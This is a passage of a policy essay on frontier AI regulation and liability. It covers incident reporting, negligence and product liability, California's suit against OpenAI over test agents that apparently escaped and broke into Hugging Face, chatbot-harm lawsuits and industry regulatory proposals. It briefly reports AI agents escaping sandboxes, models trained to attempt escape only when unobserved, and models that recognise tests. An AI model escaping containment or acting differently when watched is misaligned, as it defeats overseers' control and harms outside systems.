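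New York offers whistleblowers less protection. The final RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower provisions in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The FRONTIER Act has no such provisions either, although the discussion draft it grew out of included them. Its lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, introduced a separate AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, which LegisTrack's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists as still in committee. That bill would cover contractors and former staff as well as employees. Adding its text to the FRONTIER Act would be the simplest way to fill the gap.

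### Too many reports, and reports as evidence

Developers can reasonably object that a broad definition would give officials too many reports to review. If agents made a billion runs a year and one in a million briefly got out of its sandbox, a developer would have to file 1,000 reports a year, nearly all about harmless events. Officials might then miss the important one. The 72-hour deadline should therefore apply only when a model reaches an outside system or defeats a major control. Developers could report the other events in a monthly table. They should also have to file each report only once, and both state laws already let officials accept a federal report instead of a state one. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state reporting duties altogether. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the Act targets.

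Counting reports can also create bad incentives. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer can reduce escapes by training a model not to attempt them, or can accidentally train it to attempt them only when nobody is watching. Both would produce fewer reports. A developer can also reduce the count by searching less. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that reported late could face a fine for each day of delay, but one that never looked might never trigger the reporting deadline. Regulators should be lenient with a developer that finds and promptly reports an old incident, and penalise one that doesn't search.

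Companies also worry that a candid report will help people sue them. The worry is realistic, since California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt reports from public-records requests, but that doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand them over. The FRONTIER Act exempts assessors' reports from such requests but has no such clause for incident reports.

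Aviation again has a workable compromise. American law bars plaintiffs from using the NTSB's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a claim for damages, but lets them use the facts its investigators collect. An AI law could likewise keep a developer's incident report and the investigators' conclusions out of civil cases, while leaving the underlying logs, emails and test results available as evidence. Engineers could then write frankly about what went wrong, and a hospital whose systems an AI agent had damaged could still prove what the agent did.

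## Making developers answer for harm

Once the hospital has proved what the agent did, it still needs a legal reason why the developer should pay. There are several, which differ in what someone has to prove and who gets the money.

| Route | What someone has to prove | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fine | The developer broke a specific duty, such as publishing a safety framework | The government |
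| Negligence | The developer took less than reasonable care and caused a foreseeable kind of harm | The victim |
| Product liability for defective design | The model was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or a safer design was practical | The victim |
| Product liability for failure to warn | The developer knew or should have known of a risk and didn't warn of it | The victim |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm, however careful the developer was | The victim |
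| Consumer protection law | The developer misled the public or acted unfairly | The government, sometimes with refunds for customers |

Kaminski points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation typically isn't designed to compensate injured people, and that the kind governments usually apply to AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. If a developer pays California a fine for a late report, that doesn't help the hospital. A lawsuit can compensate the hospital and bring out internal documents that show other developers what went wrong.

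### What the fines amount to

Take a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time the developer needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (still a bill), one day of violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of yearly turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days |

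A fine of $1 million a day is about 0.7% of this developer's daily revenue. The developer would have to violate the FRONTIER Act for 1,500 days, more than four years, before it owed as much in fines as the EU could impose at once.

Even the EU's maximum fine might not deter a rushed release. If launching three months early adds $2 billion in profit, and the developer sees a 50% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is only $750 million. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model is a bigger threat, because three months without sales could cost this developer up to $12.5 billion. American legislators who want fines to deter developers should tie them to revenue, as the EU does.

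### Whether unpredictability is an excuse

Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, which is awkward when nobody can fully foresee what a model will do. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and $L$ is the size of that harm.

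Suppose agents escape from a developer's test environment 80 times a year, and 1 escape in 100 does $50 million of damage to an outsider. The expected damage is $40 million a year. Better isolation that costs $10 million and prevents half of the escapes would avoid $20 million of damage, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't install it, even though nobody can predict any single escape.

There are still good arguments for excusing the developer. People can only take care against dangers they have some reason to expect. After an accident, a lawyer can search thousands of test records for one that resembles it and claim the developer should have foreseen it. And if courts treat releasing an unpredictable model as a fault in itself, every frontier model release will be a fault, and the courts will have imposed strict liability without any legislature voting for it.

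The legal scholar Matthew Scherer warned in 2016 that courts might treat what an AI system learns after it leaves its designers as a superseding cause, an event that breaks the legal link between the designers' conduct and the harm. Victims would then get nothing from the designers. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, noted in 2015 that even strict liability generally covers only foreseeable kinds of harm.

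The opposing argument starts from the fact that the law usually requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not how it comes about. In a case that Britain's highest court decided in 1963, workers had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him badly. The workers' employer still had to pay, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play with them.

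The law holds people liable for some harms they couldn't predict. Someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if nobody knew when it would bite. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should likewise treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Courts are reluctant to apply that label to common activities, and more than a billion people use AI. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a court could apply the label to training without applying it to use.

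The second argument is stronger where the developer left out a precaution that works against failures nobody predicted, such as a sealed test environment, monitoring or a limit on what an agent can access. A developer that knows its model is unpredictable has more reason to take these precautions. But if it took them and tested the model properly, releasing the model without fully understanding it shouldn't count as negligence. If the public wants such a developer to pay anyway, a legislature should create strict liability openly.

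Developers also should not gain by failing to look for problems. Product liability law generally holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which includes what reasonable testing would have revealed. Disputes over what a developer should have known could also arise under regulation. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts only "foreseeable" risks as catastrophic, so a developer could argue that its duties never covered a disaster nobody foresaw.

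### Dividing the bill

When a model harms someone, several companies are usually involved. Suppose a software company builds a records agent on a frontier model and sells it to a hospital, where the agent deletes patient files and does $10 million of damage. If the model deleted the files despite a clear instruction not to, much of the fault is the model developer's. The software company (the deployer) is at fault if it let the agent delete files without a backup, and the hospital is at fault if an employee approved the deletion without reading the warning.

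A court might assign 50% of the fault to the developer, 40% to the software company and 10% to the hospital. The hospital would then recover $9 million of its $10 million loss. If the software company is bankrupt, some states would let the hospital collect the software company's $4 million share from the developer, while others would make the hospital bear that loss. Developers can require their business customers by contract to cover such claims, but a patient who never signed the contract can still sue the developer.

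Users often have little ability to prevent these errors. Andrew Selbst, another legal scholar, argued in 2020 that AI tools can make mistakes their users have no practical way to anticipate, which makes it hard to call those users careless. More responsibility should therefore go to whoever could have tested the tool or restricted what it could do.

The model itself can't be held liable, because it can't be sued and owns nothing with which to pay compensation. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

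California has since put the principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, and courts must decide those questions.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took OpenAI to court on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to ..." (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

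The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" but says OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". The two claims are consistent if the foreseeable danger was that some agent would escape and do damage, by whatever method.

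Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which lets the state act against something that interferes with the rights of a whole community. Neither requires him to show that OpenAI's agents injured a particular person, which helps his case because there are no known injuries.

Nuisance is the less certain of the two. California courts accepted it against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to opioid marketing. A risk of future cyberattacks is also harder to define than the hazard from lead paint in a house.

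The size of any penalty depends on how the court counts violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but according to the complaint, it had publicly disclosed only 27. If each case counted as one violation, the penalties for 80 cases would total $400,000 across both defendants, or about four minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

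Penalizing each misleading statement separately could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of some 240,000 violations.

A court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models could matter more than any money the court awards. In issuing one, a judge would be setting safety standards for a frontier developer, with far less technical help than a regulator would have. Legislators therefore have a reason to write such standards themselves, but that hardly justifies the court doing nothing until they do.

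OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (quoted in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. The complaint, however, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

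A developer has a weak defence if it argues that other laboratories have the same problem. In negligence cases, courts consider an industry's usual practice but can find the whole industry careless. The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has tested either side's account.

### Suits over chatbot harm

Most suits against AI developers concern people whom a chatbot allegedly encouraged to hurt themselves or others. These suits have produced early rulings on whether product liability, which traditionally covers products but not services, applies to language models.

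The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a Character.AI companion chatbot, killed himself. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words, that product law doesn't cover a service or intangible ideas, and that it owed no legal duty.

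In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to the National Law Review, she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also kept Google and the company's two founders in the case, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

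Other courts don't have to follow that ruling. In the California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and the product claims would fail if the court agreed, according to the National Law Review. Google argues that product liability isn't suited to a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Conway's approach is more sensible, because a developer chooses whether a chatbot keeps talking when someone mentions suicide, and that choice is the same for every customer.

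Even if a chatbot counts as a product, families still have to prove that it caused a death. Adam Raine's parents claim that ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old son to kill himself and was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). Those referrals support OpenAI's case, but they also show that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

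A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University centres on foreseeability. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The argument is more persuasive here than it would be for Hugging Face, because a person chose to commit the crime. Its strength depends on what the gunman typed into ChatGPT and whether OpenAI's systems flagged it.

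Other rulings have been procedural. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself. The question was whether the case overlapped too much with cases in state court (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a case that month about a woman's alleged stalker, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). Her lawyer said the order took less than one business day, so courts can sometimes prevent harm as well as compensate for it.

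The number of lawsuits against OpenAI is growing. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits in California. Florida became the first state to sue the company in June, calling ChatGPT a defective product and naming its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly alleging that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are among the best in the industry and that it wants rules for all AI companies, "not just one company".

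### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

The directive's preamble also says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence covers only the time before the defect became discoverable, so a developer that still controls its model has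 to keep up with new research and fix any defects it finds.

To help victims prove their claims, a court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the victim shows that they are likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

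Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work at all. A patient hurt by a faulty AI diagnosis could claim, but Hugging Face and the hospital that lost its records would have to rely on national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Free open-source software is also exempt when its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

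### Insurance

Victims who win in court can collect only what the developer is able to pay. Requiring developers to carry insurance would guarantee victims some money and give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more.

Insurers handle risk well when losses are independent. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a given year, the expected total is $100 million, and the actual total will usually fall between $80 million and $120 million. If all of them use the same model and fail together because of a single flaw, the expected total is still $100 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.

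Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude claims over generative AI from ordinary business cover. The way nuclear power is insured offers a possible solution. Each large American reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a financial interest in its competitors' safety. But there would be only six developers to share the liability, compared with about 90 reactors, so each would have to commit a large sum.

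### Harms that lawsuits can't put right

Even a shared pool couldn't pay for the largest catastrophes, so Weil proposes extra damages in smaller cases. Suppose one $500 billion disaster occurs for every 100 small accidents of the same kind. Adding $5 billion in damages for each accident would make developers bear the whole risk. But nobody knows the ratio of accidents to disasters. The US Supreme Court has also generally limited punitive damages to less than ten times the victim's actual loss, so a legislature would probably have to act before courts could award this much.

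It can also be impossible to trace whether a model caused a particular harm. Imagine that 10% of would-be attackers succeed without a model and 25% succeed with one. Of every 25 successful attackers who used the model, 15 needed it. A victim could show a 60% chance that the model made the difference, which meets the usual standard of more likely than not. If the model raised the success rate only to 15%, that chance would be one in three, and every victim would lose their case even though the model made a third of the successful attacks possible. Courts can sometimes use logs to determine whether an attacker needed the model, but someone who runs open weights on a private computer may leave none.

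An American victim may also win a judgment against a foreign laboratory but never collect because the laboratory has no American assets. The EU's rule about importers helps with commercial products, but a model downloaded free from a foreign website may have no importer. When harm is very large, can't be traced to its source, or leaves victims unable to collect damages, governments have to rely mainly on rules that prevent it.

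### Safe harbours for audited developers

A safe harbour protects developers from some lawsuits if they meet a set standard, such as passing an audit. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, proposed in 2025 that developers who volunteer for certification by a licensed private body should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Developers would know in advance what the law expected and have a strong reason to let auditors in. Ohio has offered a narrower version since 2018, giving companies with a recognised cybersecurity programme a defence to some claims over data breaches.

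The danger is that developers will do only what they need to pass the audit. Auditors also miss things, particularly in models that recognise tests, and a three-week audit is weak evidence of safety. American law has taken two approaches to whether federal approval protects medical manufacturers from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that approval protects makers of the riskiest medical devices from most state-law claims over safety. In 2009 it held that approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a claim that the warning was inadequate. The second approach suits frontier models better, because knowledge of their dangers changes quickly after release.

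Scherer's 2016 proposal is a good compromise. It would make developers strictly liable for harm caused by uncertified systems, but liable only for negligence if the system was certified. This would give developers a reason to seek certification while still letting victims of a careless developer recover their losses. An audit could also create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, but only for the risks and the version that the auditor tested. The developer should lose that protection if it hid evidence from the auditor or ignored a later warning.

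Giving developers full immunity for passing an assessment would be especially harmful alongside the FRONTIER Act. The Act would already protect licensed assessors from nearly all claims over a catastrophe, so victims might have no one left to sue.

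## Weighing what companies and their critics ask for

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly asked for full immunity in exchange for passing an assessment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the heads of both companies, and of Google DeepMind, now want outsiders to test frontier models before release. They disagree about who should run the tests and whether anyone could then stop the release. The rules could help or hurt their companies, so it makes sense to judge the proposals by their text and by who would gain from them.

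### Amodei's move from disclosure to a speed limit

Until this year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mostly argued for transparency. He expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't tell in what form, and feared that detailed rules would create pointless work while missing the real risks. He thought disclosure would show legislators which risks to regulate. In his June essay, he argued that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A developer can publish a full report on such a model and still release it without adequate safeguards.

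Amodei proposed an aviation-style regime in which a government agency or authorised private testers would examine the largest models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the others worse). The government could block or reverse a release. Aviation regulators know what loads a wing has to bear, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure two of these risks, loss of control and AI's ability to improve itself.

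By September, Amodei wanted slower progress as well as tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. Now he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies also called for slower progress.

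In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation. Besides risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, he wants limits on the pace of progress, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Unlike a pre-release test, which delays a product but lets the developer keep using the model for research, a waiting period would interrupt that research.

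Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the promise to cost much. A company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, so Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to want everyone to wait.

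### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his proposal in July. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an organisation of technical experts that the industry would fund and the US government would oversee. Hassabis sees today's cyber risks as an early warning of more serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. His proposal is based on FINRA, which inspects brokers. Reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the organisation could also slow the whole industry if necessary.

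This plan could start before Congress acts, and industry money could pay testers more than the government can. In September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The plan's weakness is that reviews are voluntary at first, so the developer that most needs one can decline it. If the industry likes voluntary reviews, it will also have little reason to ask for mandatory ones. A statute could avoid this by setting the date when reviews become mandatory.

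### Altman's forum and OpenAI's paper

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has changed his mind more than once. He told the US Senate in 2023 that he favoured an agency to license powerful models, then told it in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He now proposes a US-led international forum, which he compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Axios, the forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance.

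Altman's plan addresses a problem that domestic rules can't solve, since a dangerous model can come from any country. But the threat to withhold American models works only on countries that need them. The June restriction on Fable 5 also gave allies a reason to depend less on American models, which would weaken the threat.

OpenAI's June policy paper proposes that domestic law require the government's testing centre, then known as CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. The centre could recommend precautions but couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

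Khan notes in the paper's favour that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. A developer that ignored a published warning would also risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. But neither can undo a catastrophe, and the deadline would make the rule weakest when the testers were busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension when the centre runs late, which seems a small delay to accept for a finished test.

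### Meta, Nvidia, investors and open models

Meta has been less specific. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models are safer because many people can inspect them and no single company controls them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice but signed the White House accord. Axios heard in July that Zuckerberg was preparing a policy memo of his own.

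Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that companies should develop AI in the open if they want it to be safe. He has also warned that separate rules in each state would bring the industry to a halt. Outside scrutiny does find flaws that companies miss. But Nvidia sells chips to most developers, open and closed, and would lose sales if they trained fewer models.

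The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants one federal standard and a law that punishes harmful uses of AI rather than regulating how developers build models. The firm has invested in many young companies and would profit if they faced fewer rules, but it is still true that these companies can't spread the cost of lawyers over billions of dollars of sales.

Developers of open models object, more specifically, that many proposed duties assume the developer hosts the model and can watch what it does. Khan observes that incident reporting stops working once the weights are public, because the developer can't see the incidents. A law that doesn't account for this either exempts open models in practice or requires something their developers can't do. Developers can still meet duties that apply before they release the weights, such as testing what the model does with its refusals removed.

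These disagreements have attracted a lot of money. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to a fund of its own. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The side that wanted lighter rules started with several times as much money, though these early sums don't show what each side has spent since.

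### What changed between Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

The framework Amodei's company published with his June essay would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would rise with global revenue and repeated violations. Congress could override state safety laws only by passing a federal law at least as strong as the framework. According to The Decoder, evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

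The draft bill that Politico published in October was weaker on several of these points. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. According to Hashim, evaluators could certify themselves and wouldn't need a licence or have to meet government standards. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

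The draft would also have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have had to pass another law whenever the rules fell behind. This is a strange choice for the company, since it says AI is advancing too fast for legislators.

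Hashim thinks some parts of the draft are better than the FRONTIER Act, particularly on companies' security, failures of containment and automated AI research. But the reaction was mostly hostile. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry", and Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic as suddenly on the defensive. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that it would revise the language on state laws. In his statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for catastrophic harm.

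Amodei gave his own account on 7 December. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he says some congressional offices had asked for the text, his team went beyond its task, and he hadn't read the result. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) adds that he took responsibility and called the override of state laws too broad. He said he would have read every word twice and probably published the text if this had been a serious push for a bill.

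That may be true, but it only partly answers the criticism. Offices that ask a company for legislative language will use what they receive, whether or not the company's chief executive has read it. Amodei's November principles are much closer to the June framework and go further on state laws. They are now the best statement of what he wants, although Anthropic has not yet published a bill that matches them.

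### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Large companies can do this by supporting rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to comply with, or by weakening the rules that apply to themselves. Critics of AI companies often don't distinguish between the two, but the evidence for each is quite different.

Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller developers. If testing, audits and lawyers cost $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 2% of its revenue on them, while one with $50 billion spends 0.02%. Khan compares the audit and testing duties OpenAI proposes to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier. OpenAI's paper doesn't give a threshold for these duties, so it is unclear how many start-ups they would cover.

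Anthropic's June framework sets a threshold that exempts most start-ups, so it would be a poor way to crush small competitors. For example, the framework would not cover a laboratory with no revenue that spends $400 million a year on research, including $150 million on training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would put that laboratory in its lowest tier. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover the laboratory fully because its threshold is $100 million a year in training spending.

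The evidence that companies weaken the rules that would govern them is stronger. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to limit the state's power under SB 1047 to act before harm occurred, and the bill's sponsor largely agreed. According to 凤凰网, Amodei now says he wrote several alternative structures for the bill and most of the letter proposing amendments, because he thought the governor would veto the bill unless at least one large developer was neutral. The governor vetoed it anyway. The October draft would again have made it harder to act against a model, and would have let developers pay evaluators who met no official standard.

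Some of this has an innocent explanation. After the June restriction on its models, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, but that doesn't explain the weak rules for evaluators. Amodei says Anthropic also pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and helped Illinois pass what he considers the strongest state law.

Some readers of Amodei's post asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and accused him of trying to suppress open models that threaten his business. Legislators need technical help, and companies in every industry send them drafts. The October text was a problem because the public saw it only through a leak. Congress could require any office that uses a company's draft to publish that draft.

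Companies could have more lasting influence over the tests. OpenAI's paper proposes that CAISI develop its measures of AI self-improvement with the developers, using data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences. Officials need industry expertise here, but they can publish the methods, have outsiders validate them, and make the final decision themselves.

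### Lost innovation and lost ground to China

Free-market critics object to much of this, whoever writes the rules. They argue that rules outlast the problems they were written for, that officials rarely face consequences for delaying useful products, and that Chinese developers will keep working while American developers spend time on compliance. Not all conservatives oppose regulation, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company.

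Delaying a model's release can be expensive. If a developer earns $50 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10%, a 30-day review postpones about $410 million of revenue. If the model has a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage, the expected harm is $500 million, so the review is worthwhile only if it removes more than about four fifths of the risk. Revenue is a rough measure of what the public loses, but the example shows why critics worry about routine reviews of models that pose little danger. The cost of delay also gives developers a reason to let testers in during training, when testing need not postpone the release.

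The argument about China is much weaker against a few weeks of testing than against a long halt. Security rules may even help the United States keep its lead, since a thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the country can take reasonable precautions without losing its lead if it also tightens controls on chip exports. Tighter controls would reduce Nvidia's sales and benefit American developers, including Anthropic.

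### Everyday harms and AI as a normal technology

Other critics think the companies are asking for rules about the wrong harms. OpenAI's paper defines frontier safety as preventing catastrophes, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan calls this definition defensible but convenient, because the harms it omits are the ones that impose continuing costs on a company selling AI products. Hatheway wants independent institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, to study data privacy and the reliability of information as well as national security.

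These critics can point to people who have already been hurt. Families have sued over deaths they blame on chatbots, while no frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe on the scale these laws describe. That is a good reason to regulate both kinds of harm, but they need different tests. A classified hacking benchmark can't detect emotional reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations already measures this reliance, so a regulator could require forecasts based on that method without building a new testing system.

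Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the focus on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adapt. They would put most defences where the harm occurs. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see that someone sent it to a million strangers from a fake address. They think restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They still support disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

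This is a strong argument about misuse, and hospitals and banks will need better defences whatever happens to frontier models. It works less well for the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were inside OpenAI's own test, so there was no customer whose use a regulator could have controlled. Rules about uses also can't help when a developer is the first to discover what its model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that AI will spread slowly, but a model can break into a computer long before most businesses have worked out how to use it.

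### Stricter rules and a halt

Some critics want the government to do much more of the work itself. Under ARI's plan, federal examiners would test every covered developer from the start, judge whether its safety framework was good enough, and keep doing some of this work permanently. Private assessors would join only once officials certified that enough of them were competent, and in the final phase the government would assign one of the two assessors for each kind of risk. An emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

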